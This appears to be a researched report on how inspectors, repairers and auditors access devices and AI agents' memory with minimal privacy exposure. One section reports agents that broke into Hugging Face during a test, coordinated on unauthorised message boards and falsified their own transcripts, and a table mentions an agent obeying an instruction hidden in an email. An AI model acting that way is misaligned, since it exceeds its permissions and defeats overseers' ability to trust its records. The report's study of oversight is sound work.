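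For the second part, from October to December 2021, the researchers bought six new Windows laptops and disabled the audio driver on each. This fault is cheap to fix and gives a technician no reason to open personal files. They set up three laptops as a man's and three as a woman's, with email and gaming accounts, several weeks of browsing history, documents, photographs and a cryptocurrency wallet. They also added revealing but not nude pictures that two women had let them use.

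The researchers made 16 visits, half with a man's laptop and half with a woman's, and restored the laptops to the same starting state before each one. A hidden program took a screenshot at every mouse click and recorded every key pressed, while Windows separately logged each file opened. At two shops the technician fixed the laptop while the researcher waited, and the researchers could not recover the logs from two other shops.

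| Type of shop | Visits | Laptops left at the shop with usable logs | Technician looked at personal data | Technician copied personal files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National chain | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Regional chain | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Local shop | 8 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 16 | 12 | 6 | 2 |

Technicians looked at personal data in six of the 16 visits, or half of the 12 in which the researchers had a realistic chance of detecting it. Five opened the revealing pictures, and one opened only the browsing history. Two copied the revealing pictures to an external device, and one of them also copied a file of passwords. Three technicians cleared the list of recently opened files afterwards, and another looked only at enlarged thumbnails, which never appear in that list. A customer would have had little chance of noticing. Four of the six cases involved a woman's laptop, but the numbers are too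 small to show that technicians targeted women.

The study doesn't show whether authorised services behave better than independents, because Ceci and colleagues compared shops by size and did not report which manufacturers had approved them. The national chains had the best record, with one violation in four visits, but this is weak evidence in their favour. If size made no difference, the four national shops would still have no more than one of the six violations about 27% of the time by chance.

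The researchers also surveyed 112 people, 86 of whom had used a commercial repair service in the past five years. Of those 86, 38% thought a technician had probably or definitely looked at their data during the last repair, and 71% had noticed no safeguards. Privacy was one reason for leaving a device broken in about a third of cases, but in follow-up interviews with 30 respondents, it was the major factor for only two of 42 unrepaired devices. Cost and the device's age mattered more. Every survey respondent whom a technician had asked for a password had provided it. One interviewee cited having no money for a new phone and no other option.

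Shops may demand full access mainly because it saves time. A technician who can open everything doesn't have to guess which part has failed or call the customer back. AI companies have a similar incentive to give support staff one tool that opens any user's whole memory.

### Authorised technicians at Apple and Geek Squad

In 2016 a student in Oregon sent her iPhone to Apple for repair. Two technicians at a California facility run by Pegatron, an Apple contractor, posted intimate pictures and a video of her to her own Facebook account, so that she appeared to have shared them herself. Apple paid her a settlement reportedly worth millions of dollars, and Pegatron reimbursed Apple. The payment became public only in 2021, through a lawsuit between Pegatron and its insurers.

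Apple's contract moved the cost to the company whose employees had done the harm, but it did not prevent the harm. Apple said afterwards that it had strengthened its rules for contractors, but Ceci and colleagues cite a 2019 report of another Apple technician stealing a customer's pictures. A manufacturer that vouches for its technicians still has to control what they can open.

Technicians at Geek Squad, the repair service of the retailer Best Buy, passed what they found on customers' computers to the police. In 2011 a Californian doctor, Mark Rettenmaier, brought Geek Squad a computer that would not start. A technician recovering his files found a suspicious image, and Best Buy told the FBI. Prosecutors later charged Rettenmaier with possessing child abuse images. His lawyers discovered that the FBI had paid Geek Squad employees as informants. In 2017 a judge threw out much of the evidence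 because an FBI agent had made misleading statements to get a search warrant, and prosecutors dropped the case. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued and obtained records showing that Best Buy had hosted FBI agents at its Kentucky repair centre as early as 2008.

Best Buy said its staff came across such images by accident and that taking payment for them was wrong. The payments gave technicians a reason to search beyond what the repair required. The US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but generally not by private citizens acting on their own. Police could therefore get around the need for a warrant by rewarding technicians for searching, unless a court decides the technician was acting for the government.

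Police also hire repairers openly. In *Data Repair* (2026), a study of people who recover lost data in Bangladesh, five technicians said that police officers sometimes ask them for help in criminal investigations. The police are the customer in those cases, whereas the Geek Squad customer was the suspect, who was paying for the repair. A technician who opens an agent's memory at the user's request should take no reward from anyone else for what it contains.

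### Repair modes

Manufacturers can also design devices to prevent snooping. Samsung introduced a repair mode for its phones in 2022, and Google later added one to its Pixel phones. The owner switches on the mode before handing over the phone, and the phone restarts as if it belonged to a new user. The technician can test the screen, cameras, speakers and buttons with the phone's basic apps, while the owner's photographs, messages and accounts stay locked. The owner enters the usual PIN or password to leave the mode.

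This separates permission to operate the device from permission to read what is on it, whereas a shared password grants both. It would have been enough for many of the jobs in the Canadian survey, in which the most common phone repairs were screen and battery replacements.

Ceci and colleagues point out that the phone has to work well enough for the owner to turn the mode on, and that people may forget the mode or never hear of it. The mode is also useless for removing a virus or recovering lost photographs, because the technician must work on the data itself. Mistakes there can be permanent. Technicians in *Data Repair* worried that half-trained repairers could corrupt files that an expert might have saved. They also had a commercial reason to guard their skills, because there was too little work to support many competitors.

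### The EU Data Act

The EU Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, helps owners of connected products such as cars, appliances and industrial machines choose their own repairer. The user can tell the company that holds the product's data to share the data with a third party, such as an independent garage. The garage may use the data only for the purposes and on the conditions agreed with the user, and must delete the data when they are no longer needed for those purposes. The garage and the user can agree to a longer retention period only for non-personal data. The garage may not use the data to develop a competing product, and may pass them on only under a contract with the user.

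The Act also lets the manufacturer, as the company holding the data, insist on measures to keep its trade secrets confidential. In exceptional cases, it can refuse a request if disclosure would very probably cause it serious economic damage. It must justify the refusal in writing and notify the authorities, and the user can challenge the refusal.

These rules impose duties on repairers whether or not the manufacturer has approved them. But they cover few AI agents. The Act applies to virtual assistants only insofar as they interact with a connected product or a service tied to one. An agent that runs a household's heating could be covered, but the assistant that books Luis Reyes's appointments probably would not be. The Act's preamble also excludes information that a company has inferred from the raw data, so even if the Act covers an agent, it probably doesn't cover that agent's guess about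 dementia.

Under the Act, if the data describe someone other than the user, the company may share them only if it has a valid legal basis under the GDPR. Dana's request alone would not entitle a repairer to read about her father's health.

### The Massachusetts vehicle data law

Most new cars use a technology called telematics to send fault codes and other information to the manufacturer over the mobile network. In November 2020, Massachusetts voters approved a law requiring carmakers to give owners and independent garages direct access to this data through a standardised, open platform. Under the law, access to a car's diagnostic systems must "not require any authorization" by the manufacturer.

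The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade association, sued within weeks. It argued that federal vehicle safety law overrides the state's, as Bigelow (2026) explains in *First Circuit Appears Skeptical About Aspects of Mass. Data Law*. The state law allows carmakers to control access only through a shared platform. No such platform exists, so in the association's view the law prevents them from controlling access at all. The state replied that a carmaker could comply by switching off telematics in cars sold in Massachusetts, as two carmakers had done.

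The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, sided with the carmakers in June 2023 and told them that federal law overrode the state's. According to a summary by the law firm Seyfarth, NHTSA reasoned that attackers could use open remote access to send dangerous commands to cars, foreseeably causing crashes, injuries and deaths. It also said that switching off telematics would make cars less safe, for example by hampering the emergency response to a crash.

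Two months later the two governments found a compromise. NHTSA (2023) wrote that it would accept wireless access that worked only close to the car, because attackers could not then reach many vehicles at once. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2023) confirmed that a short-range connection such as Bluetooth would comply. Critics in Congress objected that carmakers would keep their remote access while independent repairers had to wait for the car to arrive. A letter published by Rep. Auchincloss's office (2023) challenged NHTSA by quoting its earlier statement that nobody "necessarily poses a greater cybersecurity concern than another".

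In February 2025 a federal judge rejected the carmakers' challenge to Massachusetts's right-to-repair law. She held that their association lacked standing to sue and had not proved that the law obstructed federal aims, according to MLex's *US automakers fail to get Massachusetts right-to-repair law blocked* (2025). Law360's *Alliance for Automotive Innovation v. Andrea Joy Campbell* reports that she relied on a narrow reading of what the law covers. The association told WBUR (2025) that the decision would create security risks for drivers, and it appealed. Secure Repairs, a group of security professionals who support repair rights, joined a brief supporting the state.

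At the appeal hearing on February 3, 2026, one judge said she was "troubled" by the idea that carmakers might have to disable telematics. The judges urged both sides to try mediation and look for a technical solution. The attorney general declined three weeks later, partly because she had no power to change a law that voters had passed. The court had still not ruled on August 24, according to *Automotive Right to Repair Proceeds Cautiously While Awaiting First Circuit Decision* (Bigelow and Wilson, 2026).

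Maine's voters passed a similar law in 2023, and the carmakers are challenging that one too. In April 2026 the state created a commission to oversee compliance and gave carmakers until September 2027 to provide the platform. A U.S. House committee advanced a national repair bill in May only after removing its provisions on wireless data.

NHTSA's concern about scale applies to agents. A technician who can open one user's memory, while that user is present and has agreed, can harm one household, but a stolen support login that opens every user's memory could expose millions of people. The critics' point in Congress also applies, because if only outsiders have to work one account at a time, the developer's own staff keep the more dangerous kind of access.

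### Diagnosing an agent with its memory locked

A developer could build a repair mode for agents. The technician would run the same version of the agent with the same settings and tools, but with test accounts and a memory that is empty or filled with invented facts. If the fault recurs, the user's stored data isn't needed to produce it, and the technician can look for the cause elsewhere. If the fault disappears, the memory is probably involved.

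One clean run proves little, because agents can behave differently each time. An agent that makes a mistake in one run out of five would pass ten independent tests in a row about 11% of the time, and twenty about 1% of the time.

The booking assistant could develop faults of both kinds:

| Fault | Can a technician find the cause with memory locked? | What the technician needs |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic's calendar rejects every booking | Yes | Error codes and a test account |
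| All appointments are an hour late after an update | Yes | Software version and time-zone settings |
| The assistant cannot save new facts | Usually | An invented fact to save, and the storage system's error messages |
| It mixes up Dana's bookings with another customer's | Partly | Account labels first, then perhaps the entries it confused |
| It never offers Luis a morning appointment | No | The entries it retrieved before making the offer |
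| It obeys an instruction that a stranger hid in an email | Only if the instruction was never saved to memory | The saved instruction and the email it came from |

For some repairs, a technician may have to open part of the memory, though seldom all of it. Suppose a customer's account holds 64 entries and one of them causes the fault. The technician can switch off half of them, test the agent, and keep halving the group that contains the faulty entry. After six rounds one entry remains, and it is the only one the technician has to read. This method fails if the fault depends on several entries together, or if it appears too rarely to test for.

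Dana could sometimes find the mistake herself, because she would recognise an old clinic address or a wrong birthday faster than a technician would. But Jarin and colleagues found that some agents disclose facts that never appear on the user's memory page, so the developer would first have to show her everything the assistant can retrieve.

### Who should authorise opening the memory

A repair is a service to the user, so the user should normally decide whether a technician may open the memory. Dana's permission should specify the fault, the entries or period it covers, the firm doing the work and when access ends. A general clause in the terms of service can't do this, because nobody knows in advance what will break. Permission also means little if the firm won't do the repair without it, as happened with the national chains and the battery. The booking company should therefore try the locked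 mode first and, if that isn't enough, explain why to Dana.

Her permission can't cover every secret in the note about Luis. The booking company should decide whether an outside technician may see its partner rate, and the developer should make the same decision about its unreleased model. Each could hide its own information without blocking the repair, since neither secret relates to morning appointments.

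Luis is in a harder position. Asking for his consent would be fairest, but it would mean telling him that an assistant suspects he has dementia, and if the assistant is right, he may be unable to give meaningful consent. A workable rule would keep entries about other people hidden until testing suggests that one of them is causing the fault. The technician could then read that entry and use it only to correct the fault.

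Urgent faults justify skipping these steps less often than they might seem to. If the assistant starts cancelling appointments while Dana is on a plane, the booking company can suspend it without reading anything. The company should open the assistant's memory without Dana's permission only if suspension would leave someone in danger, for example because nobody could otherwise tell which treatment the assistant had cancelled. In that case, the company should have a second person approve the access, record what the technician opened, and tell Dana promptly.

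Audits and investigations need authority from a law or an independent body rather than from the user, with limits that do not depend on the user's agreement. Someone who used an agent for fraud would refuse permission, and an auditor checking whether the assistant treats elderly patients unfairly would get a distorted sample if users could opt out individually.

### Independent repair of agents

There is almost no independent repair trade for AI agents. Commercial agents such as ChatGPT keep their memory on the company's servers, so an outsider cannot open it the way a phone shop opens a phone. Most people who fix these agents are employees or contractors of the developer or deployer. Consultants who set up agents for businesses also repair the connections and settings they installed, but they work for the deployer and usually have only the access the developer's product gives them.

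Agents that run on the user's own computer are the main exception. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, stores its memory in ordinary text files, and the owner can ask anyone to look at them. Doing so carries the same risk as leaving a laptop at a repair shop, because anyone who can open the folder can read everything in it.

Most right-to-repair laws concern physical products, so they give independent technicians little help with an agent on a company's servers. Extending these laws to agents could require developers to offer outside repairers the same locked test mode and account-by-account access that their own staff use. Without such a requirement, a user who distrusts the developer's technicians can refuse the repair or delete the memory, but deleting it may destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

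## How much of the memory an inspector needs to see

A technician repairing one assistant can often trace a fault to a single entry and leave the rest of the memory unread. Auditors, evaluators and incident investigators, however, often don't know in advance which entries, or even which accounts, matter. Reading everything exposes many people's information for no purpose, but they may never see the fault if the developer picks the records.

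HIPAA's minimum necessary rule requires hospitals to limit what they share, but it is little help when nobody knows which records contain the answer. An inspector can find the limit by writing down the question, listing the records that could answer it, opening the least revealing ones first, and widening access only for a recorded reason.

### Opening records in stages

Suppose an auditor suspects that the booking assistant offers worse appointment times to patients it believes have dementia. "Is the assistant fair?" would be too vague a question, because almost any record could bear on it. "Does the assistant offer these patients fewer mornings because of its guess?" narrows the list to a few kinds of record, which the auditor can open in this order:

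| Records | What they can settle | Whom they expose |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant's settings and written instructions | Whether anyone told it to treat these patients differently | The developer and the booking company |
| Counts of morning and afternoon offers by age group | Whether older patients get fewer mornings | Nobody, unless a group is very small |
| Redacted logs of some bookings, with the label "health guess" in place of each guess | Whether the assistant retrieved a guess before it withheld a morning | Some patients, if the redaction fails |
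| Full entries and chains of thought for a few of those bookings | Whether the guess probably affected the offer | Those patients and anyone else in the entries |
| The whole memory of an account | Whether unrelated entries also played a part | Everyone the user has mentioned |

If the instructions tell the assistant to keep mornings free for younger patients, the auditor has found a cause without opening anyone's memory. Otherwise the auditor turns to the counts, which can mislead. Suppose the assistant believes that 200 of 10,000 older patients have dementia. If it offers mornings to half of the others but only a tenth of those 200, the share of all older patients offered mornings falls from 50% to 49.2%. An auditor who looked only at that share could easily dismiss the difference as chance.

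That is a good reason to open the redacted logs, and the auditor should write it down before opening them. The note should name the unanswered question, the records that could answer it and the person who agreed to open them. The developer shouldn't be the only one who can agree, because it has an interest in the answer.

Some developers delete logs after 30 days, so evidence can disappear while an inspector works through the stages. The developer should therefore preserve all the listed records at the start and keep them sealed until the inspector has a reason to read them. Keeping records still reduces users' privacy, even when the records are sealed, because some users will have asked the company to delete them.

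### How many sessions to read

If a user reports a fault and supplies the conversation's ID, the inspector may need only that transcript. Inspectors need random samples to find faults that nobody has reported. The figures in the examples below are invented.

Suppose a fault occurs in a fraction *p* of sessions. A random session is free of the fault with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* independent sessions are all free of it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of seeing the fault at least once is therefore:

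1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, an inspector has to read 299 sessions if it occurs in 1% of them, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. Looking for a fault that is ten times rarer therefore intrudes on the privacy of about ten times as many people. These figures assume that the inspector recognises the fault every time. Measuring how common a fault is takes more reading than seeing it once. To estimate a rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point, the inspector would need to read around 1,500 sessions.

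Redaction makes those sessions less revealing, but it can miss identifiers. Suppose each transcript holds five identifiers, such as names and addresses, and the redaction software catches 98% of them. It would catch all five in 90.4% of transcripts (0.98^5), so about 288 of the 2,995 transcripts would still expose at least one. Software that caught 99.9% would leave about 15 transcripts exposed.

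This calculation treats misses as independent, but software that fails to recognise an unusual name will probably miss it every time it appears. If the software missed either all five identifiers in a transcript or none, only about 60 transcripts would expose anybody, though each would expose all five identifiers.

A classifier, which is a program that sorts sessions into suspicious and unsuspicious ones, can save people much more reading. Suppose 100,000 sessions contain 100 faults. The classifier flags 90% of the faulty sessions, and it also wrongly flags 1% of the sound ones:

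| Method | Sessions that people read | Faults they can expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1,089 | 1 |
| Larger random sample | 2,995 | 3 |
| Classifier, then people read what it flags | 1,089 | 90 |
| People read everything | 100,000 | 100 |

The 1,089 flagged sessions consist of 90 faulty ones and 999 false alarms, so about 11 in 12 of the conversations an inspector reads contain no fault. A machine has read the other 98,911 sessions, so they have been inspected too.

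Ten faults remain among the unflagged sessions, and a person would have to read about 25,600 of those sessions for a 95% chance of finding one. The classifier may also miss every instance of a fault that nobody thought to look for. Inspectors can partly guard against this by reading 299 randomly chosen unflagged sessions, which gives them a 95% chance of finding any unforeseen fault that affects at least 1% of unflagged sessions. That would bring the total to 1,388 sessions, less than half of the larger random sample.

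### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 offers evidence on what happens when inspectors start with a narrow set of records. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July during a test of hacking skills, and the company let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been working separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

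The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions the investigators could ask. Six were about which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement covered June 26 to July 13, although nearly all the transcripts dated from July 7 or later.

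These limits excluded much of what happened. OpenAI has said that agents had used unauthorised message boards during training since May, and that they continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13. Both matters were out of scope, as were the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, how the behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

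OpenAI, which could redact the published report, gave the investigators unredacted transcripts with the raw chains of thought. The transcripts came from tests, so they contained far less about ordinary users than a customer's logs would. The investigators planned to spend two days on the premises, but OpenAI invited them back twice as they asked for more data:

| Visit | Transcripts they could use | How complete the set was |
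|---|---|---|
| July 29–31 | About 80 at first, then about 200 more | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| August 5–6 | About 285 | Roughly 30% of the relevant activity |
| August 15–16 | About 1,300 | Slightly over 90% of the message board's activity from July 7 to 13 |

OpenAI had chosen the transcripts for the first two visits by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. To find out how much this search had missed, the investigators took 100 random messages from the agents' message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and they could find the writers of only three. OpenAI later found the writers of six, then repeated the test with about 300 messages and arrived at the estimate of roughly 30%.

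For the last visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for any agent that had used the message board during the incident. The investigators repeated their test and traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the new set. They could not identify the exact action behind six of those messages, partly because some transcripts ended early or were missing stretches of activity.

The wider access changed the investigators' findings. They learned only on the last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier automated search for deception had missed. They found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, although every case they saw was a small experiment. They also rewrote much of their account of how the agents had organised themselves, because they could now see who had written and read each message.

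Staged access worked here because the investigators could measure what they were missing and OpenAI agreed to supply more. Before the second visit, the investigators asked for broader data but offered to go ahead without it if their report explained the gap. OpenAI accepted that offer, saying it would need substantial extra time to assemble everything. If the inquiry had ended after that visit, the public report would have been based on less than a third of the relevant activity.

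The investigators were never able to run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model's agents had done, but could not test whether it would behave the same way in a slightly different situation. They also had no direct access to data on OpenAI's systems and depended on the company to retrieve what they requested.

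The investigators were short of both time and data. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, and a person reading 250 words a minute needs about 50 hours to read one million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often described the attackers' behaviour too charitably. The investigators could not rule out that the agents had deliberately misled them. They also did not have time to read much of the output from several of their 12 automated searches.

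Wijk and colleagues are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They say an inquiry on this scale would have been impossible in six days without AI. They also acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies and that worry about deterring future invitations affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

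### The access METR had asked for

On July 28, 2026, the day before the agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigations of this kind. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access that METR considers necessary. The list goes well beyond what OpenAI provided:

| Access METR proposed | What the investigators got |
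|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments the agents worked in | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| Automated searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the agreed questions |
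| For deeper inquiries, retraining with parts of the data removed | Outside the agreed questions |

METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner. The six-day investigation achieved that narrower aim. It established what the agents did during one week, but not why they were inclined to do it.

METR's list is broad because it concerns the causes of an agent's behavior. A transcript can show that an agent cheated, but the explanation may be in the training data, which more transcripts would not reveal. How much a search of that data affects privacy depends on what it contains. Records of practice exercises expose mainly the developer's methods, but a collection that includes users' conversations exposes the users as well. Searching with classifiers, as METR proposes, would limit that exposure in the same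 way as the screening example if people then read only the matches.

The proposal also leaves the inspector's question open-ended. If an investigator may follow any lead, almost every record could be relevant, and minimization would restrict very little. A fair compromise would let investigators of serious incidents widen both their questions and the data they examine, provided they record what led them to do so. Discovering the falsified transcripts would have been reason enough to look at what happened after July 13, when the same agents might have had more chances to alter records.

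### Twenty million ChatGPT conversations

The New York Times and other news publishers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted to know how often ChatGPT repeats their articles. To find out, they needed the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case. From October 2025 to January 2026, the publishers and OpenAI fought over whether the company had to hand over a whole sample of these conversations or only those a search picked out.

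The lawsuit had already affected users who thought their chats were gone. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who supervises the exchange of evidence in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025). The duty to keep new conversations ended that autumn.

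The publishers first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, according to the objection OpenAI (2025) later filed with the district judge. OpenAI offered 20 million. The publishers asked the court for 120 million before accepting 20 million, and in August they chose the conversations from a list that showed little more than dates. OpenAI then began to decompress them and remove identifying details.

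In October 2025 the publishers wanted all 20 million conversations in the sample, while OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. One method OpenAI described in a letter to the court was n-gram matching, which looks for runs of words that also appear in another text.

OpenAI mainly argued that handing over all 20 million conversations would be disproportionate. The publishers themselves had estimated that only 0.001% to 0.006% of them, or 200 to 1,200, were likely to be relevant to their requests. The rest could include letters to partners, questions about immigration status and details of people's finances. OpenAI cited a case about the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge had refused to hand over the chats of 2,500 users and ordered a search instead. It also cited an appeal ruling that the American markets regulator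 had no right to irrelevant wiretapped calls.

The publishers objected that negotiating search terms would reveal their lawyers' strategy, and they wanted to test the data themselves. In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the entire sample, reasoning that conversations without copied articles could still bear on OpenAI's fair use defence. For instance, OpenAI could hardly argue that copying is rare if the publishers could not examine the conversations without it.

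On January 5, 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists the three safeguards that satisfied the court. The parties had cut tens of billions of logs down to 20 million, OpenAI would de-identify them, and a protective order restricted how the publishers could use them. Stein distinguished the wiretap case because ChatGPT's users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI. He also found no authority requiring Wang to choose the method least burdensome to users' privacy. As quoted in *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, he held that she did not have to explain why she rejected the search terms.

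This ruling shows that a court's duty to minimize disclosure can be much weaker than the staged procedure. Wang weighed the users' privacy, but she did not have to try a search first and find it inadequate.

The publishers had a statistical reason to want millions of conversations in the sample. If only 0.001% of conversations are relevant, a person needs to read about 300,000 random ones to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one relevant example. A sample of 20 million would contain around 200 relevant ones, enough to estimate the rate to within about 14% of its value. With 2 million, there would be around 20, and the margin would grow to about 44%. But software could have done most of the counting without anyone reading the text.

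The lawyers also had good reason to distrust a search run by their opponent. OpenAI's search for transcripts of the Hugging Face attack had missed most of the relevant activity, even though the company was cooperating with the investigators. A neutral expert could have run both sides' searches on the full sample and given the lawyers the matches, along with a random selection of other conversations to check what the searches had missed. The lawyers would then have seen thousands of people's chats instead of millions.

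The de-identification caused a second dispute. Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Sanctions Fight Over ChatGPT Logs* reports that the publishers allege OpenAI made billions of redactions, some of which hid the names of news outlets and journalists. Two billion redactions would average 100 per conversation. *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026), on the Ukrainian site InternetUA, reports that the court called the sample unusable because of the redactions.

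In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. According to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), these dated from before the company installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected text. This brought the total close to the 120 million logs the publishers first requested.

Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that in July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting conversations and concealing tools that could search for their articles. According to Сизов, they also alleged that OpenAI had already assembled about 78 million anonymised conversations before the lawsuit and used them to check for copying. If that is true, OpenAI could have answered much of the publishers' question early, with far less new exposure of its users. In November, Rijo's *OpenAI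 quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on the main copyright claims.

### Why removing names is not enough

Names are hard to find in a conversation because they may be misspelled, shortened to a nickname or included in an email address, and some are also ordinary words. Redaction also requires deciding whether the inspector needs the name. A journalist's name might identify a private individual in one ChatGPT conversation and be evidence of copying in another, so a rule that removes every name will remove some of the evidence.

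A person can also be identifiable from a combination of facts that are harmless on their own. Suppose that in a city of 500,000 people, one resident in 100 cares for a parent with memory problems, one in 50 teaches at a school, and one in 200 arrived from abroad in the past year. If these facts are unrelated, only one person in a million has all three on average, so a carer whose transcript mentions them all is probably the only such person in the city. Redaction software that removes only names and numbers would leave all three facts in place.

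OpenAI reminded the court of AOL's 2006 release of search data. AOL had published the searches of 650,000 users with numbers in place of their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one user from her searches. This took time, local knowledge and some luck, and most of the other users were protected mainly because nobody would go to the same trouble.

Language models have greatly reduced the effort needed to identify people from anonymous text. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues gave models text with the writers' names withheld. The models extracted clues about each writer, searched a collection of profiles for likely matches, and compared the best candidates. In tests across different websites and periods, this method found up to 68% of the true matches, with about nine in ten of its answers correct. The best older method found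 almost none at that level of accuracy.

In early 2026, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University tested a situation closer to an inspector's. Anthropic had published interviews its AI had conducted with scientists and other professionals, without naming them. Li used commercially available models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which revealed who wrote the works and, in some cases, who was interviewed.

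These results don't mean that anyone could identify a quarter of all ChatGPT users, because scientists describe unusual projects and publish them under their own names, and people who post often online leave more information to compare. Asking an assistant for a recipe reveals almost nothing about the user. The risk is greatest in long conversations and in persistent memory. A language model would struggle to identify a bystander with no online presence, but a neighbour might still recognise Luis Reyes from the assistant's note.

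The findings weaken de-identification, one of the three safeguards in the ChatGPT case. If the invented figures from the redaction example applied to 20 million conversations, about 1.9 million would still contain a direct identifier. That count doesn't include people who could be identified by combining other facts. The protective order and the smaller sample therefore matter more than the court's list suggests. An inspector should delete even de-identified logs when the work ends, because future models may be able to identify people whom today's models can't.

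A developer can also test its redaction before it releases the logs. It can give 299 random transcripts to someone outside the redaction team, who then tries to identify the people in them using a current language model and the web. If the tester identifies nobody, the developer can be 95% confident that the same method would work on fewer than 1% of the transcripts. A sample of 2,995 could still include almost 30 transcripts with an identifiable person in them. The tester would have to take care with the web searches, since typing a user's unusual circumstances into a search engine discloses them to another company.

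## How inspectors' access is limited, recorded and ended

Redaction misses some names, and language models can identify people from records without names, so users also need protection from whoever reads their records. Suppose Ruth, who works for a small evaluation group, is the auditor who suspects the booking assistant of withholding morning appointments. The developer has to control her access from her background check until she deletes her last copy of the records.

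OpenAI's *Professional services security measures* (2026) sets unusually detailed public terms binding subcontractors that do consulting, implementation or support work for OpenAI or on its behalf. These subcontractors are in a similar position to memory inspectors. The terms cover every stage of access, though they fit a repair technician better than an independent auditor.

### Vetting

Vetting helps keep out impostors and people with an obvious reason to steal. Under OpenAI's terms, a subcontractor must verify each worker's identity to the highest of three levels in the US government's standard, search the past seven years of criminal records, and check sanctions lists. It may not recruit from regions in active armed conflict or under the State Department's strongest travel warning. OpenAI must receive the names of everyone on the job at least 15 days before work starts.

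Inspectors can lose evidence during the 15-day delay, because some developers keep their logs for only 30 days. Vetting also misses people who have never been caught. A criminal records check would probably not have stopped the PCAOB employees who leaked inspection plans to KPMG.

The company under inspection often makes the final decision on which inspectors to admit. In November 2026 OpenAI announced pilots in which staff from four outside groups, including the non-profit lab Transluce, will work inside the company as embedded evaluators. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These grounds are reasonable, but a company could interpret them broadly to keep out a persistent critic. The company should have to give the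 evaluation group written reasons for a refusal, and the group should be free to publish how many people were refused.

### Accounts, permissions and devices

Each inspector needs an account in their own name. If three auditors share a login, nobody can tell which of them opened an entry about a particular person. Separate accounts add almost no work to the inspection.

Need-to-know permissions limit what Ruth can leak and what a thief can reach with her password, but they also stop her from following an unexpected lead until someone approves it. OpenAI's subcontractors must review permissions at least every quarter. Transluce's pilot lasts only six weeks, so on that schedule Ruth could keep an unnecessary permission for the whole visit. Her permissions should change whenever she moves to a new set of records.

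Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and many transcripts from past training and tests. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

Critics think OpenAI has set the limits too tightly. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four groups can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. One of those, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with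 an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx argues that evaluators learn from employees what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Blocking evaluators' access to Slack is easier to defend than restricting their conversations with staff. Years of staff messages include details about customers' problems, colleagues' private lives and unreleased products, and few of the messages are relevant to the evaluators' questions. A conversation with an engineer doesn't have to reveal any of those details, and the engineer may know which records the evaluators should have requested.

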